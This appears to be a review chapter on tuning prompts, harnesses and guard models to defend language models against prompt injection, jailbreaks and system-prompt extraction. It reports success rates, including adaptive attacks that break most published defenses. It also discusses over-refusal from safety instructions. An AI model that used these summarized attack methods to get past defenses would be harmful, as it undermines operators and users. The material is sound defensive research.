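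Jawad and Brunel then ran a new-attack test with four published attack collections kept out of the tuning. The table covers three of the collections and 30 system prompts typical of real applications. It shows how often an attack recovered the meaning of the system prompt, according to a judging model. Each range runs from the lowest collection average to the highest.

| | No defense | One-sentence instruction | Tuned shield |
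|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 42–54% | 28–40% | 8–13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 34–78% | 18–51% | 2–5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27–32% | 11–16% | 4–6% |

The fourth collection is a modified version of one of the others, and a cruder defense was much less effective against it. This defense, a filter that blocked any reply containing five consecutive words from the system prompt, let through 3% of the original attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, slightly fewer than the shield's 5%. It let through 48% of the modified attacks, while the shield let through 6%.

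This test was an easy one, however, because the shield was tuned on stronger attacks than it was tested on. The tuning attacks succeeded almost every time against several undefended models, while those in the held-out collections succeeded far less often. The first memory suffix failed when it was tuned on weaker attacks and then faced stronger ones. Jawad and Brunel warn that a shield may not work against unfamiliar families of attack, and they leave to future work whether a shield tuned for one model protects another.

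The averages are also hard to translate into risk. A 13% average over 22 attacks could mean that about four of the 30 system prompts leak to every attack and the rest to none, or that every prompt leaks to two or three attacks. In the second case, an attacker who tried all 22 would get every prompt.

Jawad and Brunel did not test adaptive attacks, and other work on extraction suggests that this matters a lot. *PSM*'s one-sentence instruction was a weak defense, but *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) reports that a similar instruction weakened nearly all the attacks tested, none of which were designed to bypass a defense. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an attacker instead learned from the defender's replies over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually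 failed. Only a filter on the model's output prevented all leaks, across 15,000 attacks. Output filtering probably did better there than in Jawad and Brunel's test because the filter protected specific secrets, which are easier to recognize than the general meaning of a long prompt.

### Accuracy and safety in one search

In an earlier method, *Survival of the Safest*, Sinha, Cui and colleagues (2024) tuned prompts for both ordinary work and safety, giving the optimizer a separate critic for accuracy and for safety. The optimizer revised a group of prompts for one goal until they stopped improving, then for the other, and finally merged promising prompts. The researchers describe their method as the first to include safety and security in prompt optimization. Robust Prompt Optimization, from the same year, instead includes an attacker in the tuning.

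They tested only against a fixed set of attacks. The 60 harmful requests for tuning and the 150 for testing came from the same collection, SALAD-Bench, and covered the same six categories of harm. On two of the three tasks where they compared optimizers, there was little room to improve safety. PromptBreeder, which optimizes only accuracy, produced prompts that scored 1.00 for safety on classifying sentiment and 0.96 on sorting animals. A prompt that confines the model to a narrow task may prevent most harmful answers as a side effect.

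The third task, on spelling, shows a conflict between accuracy and safety. With all the weight on accuracy, the method found a prompt that scored 0.71 for accuracy and 0.44 for safety. With equal weights, the scores were 0.61 and 0.93. (The paper's text has the weights the other way round, but the scores only make sense this way.) With 50 test examples per task, the loss of accuracy could be due to chance, but the safety gain is too large for that. One of the runners-up that Sinha and colleagues list scored 0.69 for accuracy and 0.80 for safety. An operator might well prefer it to the winner if the task matters and few users make harmful requests.

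### What the usefulness checks miss

In a weighted sum, a large gain in safety can offset a loss of usefulness. The mix of examples implicitly set the weights in GEPA's score for the memory suffix. In the second stage, a suffix that blocked every memory would have been right on 20 of the 24 validation results, before any deduction for length. The suffix that GEPA selected did better, but only four of the 24 results could reveal a loss of usefulness.

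Pulipaka and colleagues therefore tested the finished suffix on 70 harmless requests per model, each asking the assistant to remember something about the user. Five models saved a memory for every request, and Claude did for 69. The saved memory matched the request in 89% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Most mismatches came from dropped details. Without results for undefended assistants, we can't tell whether the suffix caused any of the mismatches.

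All 70 requests were explicit, and none came with a document. The suffix allows an assistant to save a memory only when the user asks, so it also rules out saving a useful fact the user mentions in passing, such as an allergy in a question about recipes. An assistant could lose that ability completely and still pass the check. The check also omits requests to save something from a document, where an assistant is most likely to confuse the user's words with the document's.

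Users also lose warnings, because the tuned suffix forbids the assistant to mention an injection. When undefended Claude saved no memory during an attack on the behavior subset, it openly rejected the injected request or flagged it as untrusted 42% of the time. With the suffix, users get a cleaner answer but don't learn that someone has tampered with the document.

Jawad and Brunel protected usefulness with a threshold:

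total score = L + 100 × max(0, 0.9 − U), where lower is better

U measures how well answers to harmless questions hold up when the shield is added. Each answer is scored by its similarity to a reference answer written by GPT-4o. For each question, the score with the shield is divided by the score without it, and U is the average of these ratios. Falling one point short of the 0.9 threshold is penalized as heavily as letting all 50 attacks recover the whole prompt instead of none of it, so in practice the optimizer cannot gain secrecy by letting U fall below 0.9.

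U is the weak point because it is an average of ratios, which can exceed 100% even when most answers get worse. If nine answers have a ratio of 0.8 and one has a ratio of 4, because the unshielded answer was very unlike the reference, U is 112%. Final values ranged from 99.7% to 114.8%, and those above 100% may not mean that the shield against extraction improved ordinary answers. Reporting the share of answers that got worse would avoid this problem.

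For some tasks an operator can measure usefulness directly. *SecureForge* (2026) compares prompts, including one tuned by GEPA, for getting models to write code with fewer security weaknesses. One of its measures is the share of programs that both pass their tests and contain no weaknesses, so a program that does nothing doesn't count toward the share. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on complete computing tasks, such as debugging and deploying software, and measured both whether the agents finished the work and whether attacks succeeded. Hardening the prompt cut attack success from 58.2% to 14.3%, but the drop in completed work varied from model to model.

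Harmless requests that resemble attacks are the most likely to be refused. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) measured how a safety instruction in the system prompt affected responses to harmless requests about sensitive subjects. Complete refusals rose from 2.3% to 13.3% on GPT-5.2 and from 4.7% to 11.7% on GPT-oss-20b. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes a similar problem in safety training, where adding generic harmless data can improve some measures while the model still refuses many harmless requests that are close in meaning to harmful ones. A check of ordinary questions could miss such refusals. For a prompt that guards against extraction of its instructions, the check should include questions such as "What can you help me with?" or "Why can't you discuss refunds?", which a model can answer properly only by revealing a little about those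 instructions.

Rules written after successful attacks can avoid the side effects that Noor and Jiang saw. Hu and Hooi (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, tested a jailbreak defense that adds such rules and found no rise in wrongful refusals as the rules accumulated. The rules describe an attack's method but not its harmful topic, which may be why the defended model still answered harmless questions on the same topic. They also report that the defense remained effective in an adaptive test.

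## Attack and defense prompts optimized in turns

Pulipaka and colleagues tuned their memory suffix against one attack and then a stronger one, and had to supply both attacks themselves. In co-optimization, an attacker inside the optimization loop generates new attacks as the defense improves.

Two methods optimize attack and defense prompts in turns using numerical gradients. *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (2024) alternately updates one attack string and one defense string, with an added objective to preserve answers to harmless requests. *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (2024) optimizes a defensive suffix for 500 steps on an open model, Llama-2-7B-chat. Numerical gradients require access to a model's weights, so a defender using a closed model has to optimize the suffix on an open one, and it may not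 transfer. Written critiques don't require the weights, and AEGIS uses them to improve both the attack and defense prompts.

### How AEGIS alternates

Each round of AEGIS has two halves. In the first, the defense prompt stays fixed while the critique-and-rewrite loop produces new attacks. AEGIS scores them against the current defense, keeps the best few, and repeats this for eight steps by default. It then selects the attack with the highest score on validation essays. In the second half, that attack stays fixed while AEGIS optimizes the defense prompt in the same way.

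The attacker's score depends on how much of the possible grade increase an attack achieves:

G = (grade with attack − original grade) / (maximum grade − original grade)

On a ten-point scale, raising an essay from 8 to 9 gives G = 1/2, while raising one from 1 to 2 gives only 1/9. If the essay already has full marks, G is zero. The general forms of the two scores are:

attack score = w₁ × ASR^p₁ + w₂ × G^p₂

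defense score = w₃ × TPR^p₃ + w₄ × TNR^p₄

The main experiments set every weight w to ½ and every exponent p to 1, which gives the simpler formulas shown earlier. A larger exponent gives more weight to improvements near the top of the range. With an exponent of 2, raising the TNR from 0.8 to 0.9 counts nearly six times as much as raising it from 0.1 to 0.2, which would suit an operator who wants very few false alarms.

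Liu and colleagues critique the defender's missed attacks and false alarms separately, and use each critique for a separate rewrite. This makes sense because the two kinds of error usually need opposite edits: missed attacks need a wider definition of an attack, and false alarms need a narrower one. AEGIS also keeps a buffer of recent critiques and shows them to the critic, so that the critic suggests something new when the same prompt comes up again.

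The buffer stores comments rather than past opponents. AEGIS does carry its small pool of attacks into the next round and score them again, so an old attack can return if the defense no longer stops it. But the defender trains against only the best attack of each round, which leaves AEGIS open to the cycling described earlier, in which a defense improves against the latest attack but gets worse against previous ones.

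### Results on the student essays

For tuning, Liu and colleagues used 50 harmless essays written by a GPT model, 40 for optimization and 10 for validation. They tested on the 143 student essays with injections and 100 honest essays from the same course. They ran the whole procedure three times with GPT-4.1-mini and averaged the results.

| Defense | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, starting prompt | 0.08 | 0.99 |
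| AEGIS, round 1 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| AEGIS, round 2 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| AEGIS, round 4 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| AEGIS, round 6 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| AEGIS, round 8 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Hand-written prompt | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 Guard, a safety classifier | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Filter for statistically unusual text | 0.54 | 0.73 |

Some of these figures differ by a point or two elsewhere in the paper. With 143 essays, the final TPR is uncertain by about six points either way, so the advantage over the hand-written prompt is unlikely to be chance. The rise from round 4 to round 8 is about nine essays and is less certain.

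The better detection came with more false alarms. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 essays contain an injection. The hand-written prompt would catch about 13 of them and wrongly flag 88 honest essays, while the final AEGIS prompt would catch about 17 and wrongly flag 108. That is about five more honest essays flagged for each additional injection caught, and with either prompt most of the flagged essays are honest. The optimizer's score does not discourage this trade, because it gives the detection and false-alarm rates equal weight however rare attacks are. In the one run whose prompts the paper prints, the later versions also instruct the model to report an injection whenever it is in doubt.

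This is a real test on new attacks, but the comparison with the hand-written prompt may not be entirely fair. That prompt was adapted from a detection prompt from the same course, and every injection in the test set had already escaped detection there. The gap between the two prompts might be smaller on a random sample of the students' attacks.

On this test set, Liu and colleagues tested the evolving attacks against the hand-written prompt, but never tested the final defense against an attacker optimized against it. The attacks from round 2 achieved 67% of the possible grade increase, and those from rounds 6 and 8 achieved all of it and escaped detection every time, even though AEGIS had not optimized them against that prompt. The hand-written prompt's 64% detection rate on the students' injections was therefore a poor guide to how it would do against machine-written ones, and the 0.84 for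 the AEGIS prompt could be just as poor a guide to how it would do against an optimizer. Running the final attacker for one more round against the final defense would have given some indication.

### How much the evolving attacker contributed

By the end of round 1, the TPR had risen from 0.08 to 0.68, about four-fifths of the total gain. The defender had trained against only one attack by then, so this part of the gain did not depend on repeated turns of attack and defense. The starting prompt was also easy to improve. In the printed example, the model was told to look for content unrelated to the task, but a passage meant to influence a grade is closely related to grading, and almost any critique of a missed attack would include this flaw.

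The remaining seven rounds raised the TPR by 0.16 and lowered the TNR by about 0.02. Even that gain was not all due to the evolving attacker, since the defender would have improved somewhat by rewriting its prompt for seven more rounds against an unchanged attack.

The most direct evidence is that the defender trained against a static set of attacks had a lower TPR, which Liu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The TNR stayed at about 0.9 with or without an evolving attacker. The paper shows this comparison only as a plotted curve, but gives approximate sizes for two other effects. Removing the buffer lowered the TPR by about 5%, and using one kind of critique instead of two lowered it by more than 10%, so how the critic received its feedback seems to have mattered too.

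The static comparison also doesn't show why an evolving attacker helps. An attacker that improves over eight rounds produces stronger and more varied attacks than a static set, and either difference could explain the result. A fairer test would be to save the eight attacks from a finished run and tune a new defender against all of them at once, for the same number of steps. If the new defender did as well as the one tuned in turns, operators could reuse a good collection of attacks instead of alternating between attack and defense.

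Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in *RvB*, also by alternating attack and defense without changing any model's weights. After each successful jailbreak, their defender adds rules to a guardrail, a filter placed around a model. Over four rounds, the share of the latest attacks that the guardrail stopped rose from 0% to 45%, while false alarms stayed rare. The average number of turns the attacker needed to succeed rose from 1.5 to 11.1.

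Huang and colleagues checked for cycling, which Liu and colleagues did not. They tested each round's guardrail on the attacks from all four rounds, and later guardrails did better even against the oldest attacks. This shows no cycle, although four rounds may be too few for one to appear. The same check on AEGIS would need only 72 tests, pairing each of its eight attacks with each of its nine defense prompts.

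The guardrail was also tested on prompts from four jailbreak collections not used in tuning. On one, tuning raised the share of prompts it stopped from 96% to 99%, and on another the share reached 100%. These gains are small because the untuned guardrail already stopped nearly everything. Yet the guardrail that stopped 99% of one collection let through 55% of the prompts its current attacker produced. A high score on a standard collection is therefore weak evidence of resistance to an active attacker.

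### Moving the AEGIS prompt to other models

The true negative rates and the results of running AEGIS from scratch on other models help explain why the final prompt transferred unevenly. Each cell in the table gives the true positive rate (TPR) followed by the true negative rate (TNR).

| | Prompt copied from GPT-4.1-mini, round 8 | AEGIS run on the model itself, round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.15 / 1.00 | 0.34 / 0.94 |
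| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.39 / 1.00 | 0.89 / 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.98 / 0.92 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | not tested | 0.82 / 0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | not tested | 0.90 / 0.84 |

With the copied prompt, the two smaller models raised no false alarms because they rarely raised any alarm. Flash-Lite could do much better with a prompt of its own, so its problem was mostly that the copied prompt didn't suit it. GPT-4.1-nano improved far less, which suggests that it is not good enough at recognizing injections for any prompt to help much.

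Even the good result on Gemini 2.5 Flash was partly luck. With the prompts copied from rounds 2 and 3, that model's true negative rates were 0.51 and 0.54, so it flagged about half of the honest essays. The same prompts had rates of 0.88 and 0.89 on GPT-4.1-mini, where AEGIS had tuned them, so an operator who copied the round 2 prompt could not have predicted the problem from the original results. (The paper's table of true negative rates labels the Gemini model 2.0 Flash.)

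All the AEGIS evidence comes from grading essays, where the defender only has to give a verdict on a finished text, whereas an agent that reads email and moves money has to keep working while under attack.

### A reviewer in place of an attacker

*EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) optimizes defenses for agents of that kind. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it reads and which of its tool calls go through. EvoSafeHarness leaves the model unchanged and searches for a pair H = (P, C), where P is a set of written policies and C is a program that enforces decisions outside the model. Like a hardened system prompt, P works only as far as the model follows it, but C can block an action whatever the model outputs.

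The search is a language-feedback loop with three roles. A Designer, by default Claude Opus 4.8, reads a description of the application along with the failures of earlier candidates, then writes a new policy and program. A reviewer, which Li and colleagues call the Criticizer, inspects the candidate before any test. The candidates that pass go through progressively larger tests, and an Analyzer turns the results into written lessons for the next attempt. Candidates compete on:

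score = benign utility − attack success rate

Benign utility is the percentage of harmless tasks that the agent completes. Blanket refusal does not help the search, because a harness that refused everything would score zero, whereas the undefended agents averaged about 37% in the main experiment.

EvoSafeHarness is one-sided in that its training attacks stay fixed throughout the search. The reviewer partly fills the attacker's role by checking each rule for easy ways to get around it while pursuing the same aim. It is not given the test tasks, earlier results or the Designer's reasoning. If a rule depends on an incidental feature of the benchmark, such as a file name, the reviewer sends it back for revision. In the memory experiment, instructing the critic to write general rules had not been enough.

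Li and colleagues tested the reviewer's effect by running three searches with it and three without, all for agents based on Kimi K2.5. The search score comes from 30 tasks used to guide the choice of harness, and the held-out score comes from 100 other tasks.

| | Finance | Telecom | File system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search score with reviewer | 65 | 85 | 35 |
| Search score without | 65 | 95 | 45 |
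| Held-out score with reviewer | 69.0 | 85.2 | 81.4 |
| Held-out score without | 50.5 | 76.2 | 50.5 |

Without the reviewer, the searches did as well or better on their own data but lost an average of 19.5 points on held-out tasks. In telecom, the result on the search's own data was misleading because the harness protected personal data with a rule that applied to two tools by name, so an equivalent tool under another name would have bypassed it. In the file-system search, the Designer found on its own that one of its rules depended on file names and wrote two better candidates. The selection procedure still chose the brittle one because the candidates tied on score and the better ones cost more to run.

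The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Each cell in the table reflects a single search. In finance, an audit found no name-dependent rules in either harness, so something else must explain the 18.6-point gap. In their main experiment, Li and colleagues also ran a reviewed file-system search for the same model, with an earlier version of the reviewer. Its held-out score was 51.4, 30 points below the reviewed search in the table and about equal to the unreviewed one. Across all three domains, the main experiment's harnesses averaged 67.3, 8 points better than the unreviewed searches. A reviewer probably helps, but it would take several searches per condition to tell whether the benefit is closer to 8 points or 20.

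### Held-out tasks, new tools and an adaptive attacker

The main experiment ran a separate search for each of the 15 combinations of five models and three domains. On held-out tasks from the same benchmark, direct attacks, in which the user makes the harmful request, succeeded 12.6% of the time, down from 50.9%. Indirect attacks succeeded 7.4% of the time, down from 40.4%. Benign utility fell from 83.1% to 79.8%. Progent, an existing defense that restricts an agent's privileges, had similar attack success rates, but its utility was 56.4%. This was a fixed-attack test, since the held-out attacks came from the same benchmark as the training attacks.

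Li and colleagues then took harnesses optimized on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, and ran them unchanged on AgentDyn, which has unfamiliar tools and longer, more open-ended tasks. No attacks succeeded, and the agents completed 75.0% of their tasks, slightly more than the 73.3% they completed without a defense. In one case, when a user asked to reorder a shirt, the defended agent completed the purchase, while the undefended agent stopped to ask for confirmation. Three existing defenses also kept attack success below 3% on average, but agents using them completed between 0% and 39% of their tasks.

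This is good evidence that the harnesses had not memorized tools or tasks, but weaker evidence that they work against new attackers, because AgentDyn uses the same general attack setting as AgentDojo and the attacks succeeded only 12.8% of the time even without a defense. For one of the three models, the undefended rate was 1.7%, so a defense could improve it very little.

In an adaptive test, Li and colleagues froze a harness for GLM-5.2 and let another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, revise each attack up to 16 times. The attacker saw what the agent had done and the judge's ruling. The original attacks succeeded on 10.7% of tasks. The first two revisions did not raise this rate, but it rose to 14.3% after four attempts and 17.9% after eight, with no further increase.

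Li and colleagues conclude that the harness stays robust, but their test is too small to support much confidence in that. The three percentages match three, four and five successes out of 28 tasks. If that was the sample, the true rate after 16 attempts could be anywhere from about 6% to 37%. They also report no run of the same attacker against an undefended agent, so the attacker's strength is hard to judge. GLM-5.2 was fairly resistant to begin with. In the main test on this benchmark, ordinary attacks succeeded 14.3% of the time with no defense and 8.6% with the harness.

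Some harms got past the harnesses regardless of how the attack was written. Of the 1,050 attacks in the main experiment, 479 succeeded without a defense and 105 with one, but for three kinds of harm the success rate did not fall. For example, 9 of 15 scams that targeted a client succeeded without a defense, and 9 of 15 succeeded with one. The agent was sending an email it had permission to send, to the right person, and the harm was in what the email said. Code can check whether an action matches a user's request, but it can't easily check whether a message is honest.

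The finished harnesses also suggest limits to what a hardened prompt can do alone. The search could combine written instructions and code freely, and 6 of the 15 harnesses gave the agent's model no additional instructions. In one telecom search, a general safety instruction stopped no attacks beyond those the code already stopped, and it lowered utility on the search tasks from 100% to 90%, so the Designer removed it. All 15 harnesses check what the agent is about to do. In one finance task, an injection changed a user's order to buy shares into a sale. The harness didn't detect the injection, but it blocked the sale because the user had asked to buy.

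### A model that writes a new prefix for each input

AEGIS and EvoSafeHarness produce the same defense for every input. In *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead train a small model to write a different safety prefix for each one. Their method, EvoSafety, places the prefix before the user's message and leaves the main model unchanged. The prefix-writing model has 3 billion parameters, making it much smaller than most models it could protect.

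EvoSafety uses scores rather than critiques to train the prefix writer and an attacking model in turns over four rounds. The training method is GRPO, the reinforcement learning method compared with GEPA earlier. The attacker draws on a library of known attack methods. The defender has a memory bank of past successful attacks and receives the two most similar to each new input.

If EvoSafety rewarded only safe responses to harmful requests, the defender could learn to write the same refusal instruction every time. Zhang and colleagues therefore mix in harmless mathematics questions. A harmful request earns a reward of 1 for a safe response, ½ for a borderline one and 0 for an unsafe one. A harmless question earns nothing if the answer is wrong, and otherwise:

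reward = 0.8 + 0.2 × (1 − answer length / maximum length)

The second term rewards shorter answers so that GRPO can learn even when every answer is right. Zhang and colleagues chose questions that a model almost always gets right, so that a wrong answer would probably be caused by the prefix. But GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of answers, and without the second term, a group of right answers would have none.

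The trained model has two modes. In Steer mode, the prefix instructs the main model, much like a system prompt. In Guard mode, EvoSafety blocks the input if the same prefix would lead the main model to refuse. The table shows how often attacks got through, averaged over three main models with about 4, 8 and 70 billion parameters. All the test attacks had succeeded against the undefended models.

| Source of attacks | Steer | Guard |
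|---|---|---|
| Methods in the training library | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| A method outside the library | 18.1% | 1.2% |
| The attacker trained alongside the defense | 10.3% | 0.0% |

In Steer mode, the unfamiliar method succeeded nearly three times as often as the familiar ones. Part of this gap exists because the unfamiliar method is harder to stop. It also succeeded more often than the familiar ones against TriPlay-RL, another defense trained with an evolving attacker (26.1% versus 17.7%). The gap also varies between new methods. A different group of held-out methods succeeded against EvoSafety in Steer mode 7.4% of the time on average, barely more often than familiar attacks.

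Guard mode did far better than Steer mode with the same prefixes. Apparently, recognizing an attack was easier than getting the main model to act on the warning. This fits the results from EvoSafeHarness, where most of the protection came from enforcement outside the model. But blocking can also stop legitimate questions, and Zhang and colleagues measured false alarms only on school mathematics and general exam questions, of which Guard mode passed 100% and 99.5% respectively. Neither set resembles an attack, and the mathematics questions come from the same collection as the harmless training data, so we don't know how often Guard mode would block a legitimate question about, say, medication doses.

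Removing the memory bank nearly doubled the success rate of familiar attacks in Steer mode, from 6.5% to 12.8%. When Zhang and colleagues added the current attacks to the memory without retraining, Guard mode stopped 100% of the supposedly unseen attacks on two of the three main models. This was closer to a fixed-attack test, because the defense now had examples of those attacks to consult, but it does show that an operator can respond to a new attack within minutes by storing it.

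*EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method, which also writes a defensive prompt for each suspicious input. Its guard model was trained on attacks from two methods against one small model, Qwen-7B. In tests with five attack methods, attacks on Qwen-7B succeeded 40% to 59% of the time with no defense and at most 8.1% of the time with the guard model. Three of the five methods were not used in training, so the defense generalized to new attacks. However, the attacks were made for the undefended model and did not adapt to the defense.

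### What each defense keeps from its past opponents

The next table compares the three main systems. Since they faced different tasks and models, the attack success rates do not rank them.

| | AEGIS | EvoSafeHarness | EvoSafety |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the method optimizes | One detection prompt | Written policy and code | A small model that writes prefixes |
| Feedback to the defender | Written critiques | Written lessons and a review | Numerical rewards |
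| Attacker during tuning | Evolves | Fixed set | Evolves |
| Past attacks | Small pool, with only the best one used | All remain in the search tests | Memory bank, with two shown per input |
| Fixed-attack test | None reported for the final prompt | 10.0% | 6.5% Steer, 0.0% Guard |
| New-attack test | 16% undetected | 0.0%, with new tools but similar attacks | 18.1% Steer, 1.2% Guard |
| Adaptive test | None | 17.9% after 16 attempts | None |

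EvoSafeHarness has the simplest protection against forgetting: it tests every serious candidate on the same set of attacks, so a harness that stops handling an old attack loses points. Because the set is fixed, the attacks never get harder. *SafeEvolve* (2026), which revises a safety system prompt and a collection of written procedures, is stricter. It runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and rejects any revision that makes safety, usefulness or the agent's general competence worse.

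EvoSafety can learn to defend against new attacks without getting worse at stopping old ones. When Zhang and colleagues continued training on the held-out attack methods, their average success rate in Steer mode fell from 7.4% to 1.8%, and familiar attacks succeeded no more often than before. But the memory can only help against attacks that resemble something in it.

None of the three papers settles whether a defender needs an evolving opponent. Only Liu and colleagues compared one-sided with two-sided prompt tuning, and they did so on one task without controlling for attack strength. Zhang and colleagues showed that both sides improved from round to round, but they didn't train a defender against a fixed attacker for comparison. EvoSafeHarness did well without an evolving attacker, but it also had code, a reviewer and a separate search for each application.

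A defender trained against an evolving attacker can still fail against a different one. In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an attacker that keeps an explicit, growing pool of strategies, and ran it against the published defenders from two earlier co-optimization methods, one of them MAGIC. Both methods train model weights instead of prompts. The attacker succeeded more than 92% of the time against every defender.

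## Tests in which the attacker adapts to the finished defense

In computer security, a defense counts as robust only if the strongest attackers cannot reliably get past it. Researchers assume these attackers know how the defense works, a principle that dates to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 writing on military cryptography. This assumption is cautious but practical, because designs leak and operators can't choose their attackers.

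*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on language models has neglected this principle. Papers that propose a defense usually test it on attacks collected earlier, or run a standard automated attack with little compute and don't adapt it to the defense. Research on image classifiers had the same problem, and variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defenses published at leading conferences. An algorithm can find such attacks on image classifiers with little compute, but human experts still often beat automated methods against language models. A strong adaptive test of a prompt therefore takes more work, and a weak test is easier to mistake for a strong one.

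### Access, budget and success

The result of an adaptive test means little without a description of the attacker. An attacker may have the model's weights, see the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, or see only its text. Results also depend on how much the attacker knows about the defense. MELON, a defense that runs an agent twice and compares its actions, let through 76% of attacks on Llama 3.3 70B when the attacker knew nothing about MELON, and 95% when Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker full details.

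An attacker may also be able to see the target model's reasoning. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports experiments in which an attacker had 150 attempts per case. Showing the attacker the target's reasoning raised its success rate from 27% to 39% against Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from zero to 8% against Gemini 4 Argon. Reasoning therefore seems to help attackers, although Biddulph and Carroll had found that it didn't help GEPA discover exploits.

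An attack's query budget should include the queries used to prepare it. *PISmith* (2026) trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning, then gives it ten attempts per case. The training takes 15,000 queries to the target. Spread over the 1,700 cases in the paper's main test, that adds about nine queries per case, but an attacker with only one case would need all 15,000.

Researchers can count success for each attempt or for each case, where a case counts if any attempt on it works. The two measures can give opposite impressions. In a competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, only 0.2% of submissions succeeded against one version of GPT-5 Mini with a defensive prompt, but at least one participant broke the defense. The check for success can also be wrong. The SEP benchmark counts an attack as successful if the reply contains a particular word. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026)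 read 1,024 replies and found 67 that contained the word although the model had not followed the injection.

*AttriGuard* (2026) is a good example of a paper that fully specifies its attacker. The attacker has a written description of the defense and can see which actions the defense blocked, but not the model's internal states. It gets 200 attempts per case.

### Twelve defenses retested

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses: three prompts, three training methods, four filters, and two methods that rely on information hidden from the attacker. They used numerical gradients, reinforcement learning, and an evolutionary search, which was a language-feedback optimizer modeled partly on GEPA. They also held the competition, which had more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. For each defense, they chose the attacks they expected to work best and checked the successes by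 hand. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

Two of the prompt defenses were hand-written. Spotlighting marks off parts of the input with special delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Nasr and colleagues summarize the results as a rise in attack success rates from as little as 1% with static attacks to above 95% with the search. The table breaks this down by model, and each cell gives the success rate of a static attack followed by that of the search. The search had up to 800 attempts on each of 80 cases. Meta-SecAlign is a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injections.

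| | No defense | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% / 100% | 28% / 99% | 21% / 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% / 100% | 28% / 99% | 25% / 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 5% / 96% | 1% / 99% | 4% / 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% / 75% | 0% / 47% | 0% / 69% |

The 1% figure is for Spotlighting on Meta-SecAlign. Static attacks on that model succeeded only 5% of the time without the prompt, so most of the apparent protection came from the model's training. On Gemini and Llama, the prompts barely helped even against static attacks.

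GPT-5 Mini is an exception to the summary. Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate on it from 75% to 47%. That drop is larger than the choice of 80 cases would explain, but results also vary a lot between runs of the search. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would overcome GPT-5 Mini, but they did not test this.

Competition participants found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Even a well-funded automated test can therefore miss weaknesses that people find.

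### Robust Prompt Optimization, before and after

The third prompt defense was the defensive suffix from *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, known as RPO. Its history is instructive because Zhou, Li and Wang, who developed it in 2024, had tried to anticipate an adaptive attacker. Their objective was:

min over s of L_safe(a\*, s), where a\* is the attack a that minimizes L_adv(a, s)

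Here s is the suffix, L_adv is low when the model is likely to comply with a harmful request, and L_safe is low when it is likely to refuse. The optimizer looks for the suffix that makes refusal most likely under the attack that currently works best.

They tuned a 20-token suffix on Llama-2-7B with 25 harmful requests and three kinds of attack. Every 50 steps, the program generated new versions of two of the three kinds against the current suffix, then selected the most effective attack for each request. At every step, it used numerical gradients to find promising token replacements in the suffix and kept the one that made refusal most likely.

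The defense looked excellent on JailbreakBench, a benchmark that used the same three kinds of attack. The success rate of the strongest kind fell from 82% to 16% on the open model Vicuna and from 50% to 6% on GPT-4. A gradient attack's success rate fell to zero on all six models. The defense did poorly only against a collection of hand-written jailbreaks, which still succeeded 70% of the time on Vicuna, down from 79%.

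HarmBench was a harder test, with new kinds of harmful request and four attack methods not used in tuning. The table shows average success rates separately for the two methods used in tuning and the four new ones.

| | Familiar, no defense | Familiar, with RPO | New, no defense | New, with RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 58% | 25% | 43% | 32% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21% | 6% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 39% | 19% | 21% | 18% |
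| GPT-4 | 28% | 20% | 15% | 13% |

The suffix lowered the success rate of new attacks, but much less than that of familiar ones, and hardly at all on the two GPT models. Even a familiar method could become effective again when the requests changed. On GPT-4, one such method's success rate fell from 50% to 6% in the first benchmark but only from 34% to 31% in the second.

Zhou and colleagues also ran an adaptive test, in which they optimized attacks with the finished suffix in place. On Vicuna, the strongest attack's success rate rose from 16% to 20%, and the gradient attack's rose from 0% to 1%. On Llama-2, both stayed at 0%. They described RPO as resistant to adaptive attacks but warned that it rarely gave full robustness and that stronger attacks might break it.

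Their theorem about unknown attackers provides less assurance than it seems to. It compares the defended model's safety against the tuning attacker with the undefended model's safety against the new attacker, so it never considers the defended model against the new attacker. As printed, the guarantee also improves as the new attacker becomes more likely to be the stronger of the two, although they correctly note in the accompanying text that protection may then degrade.

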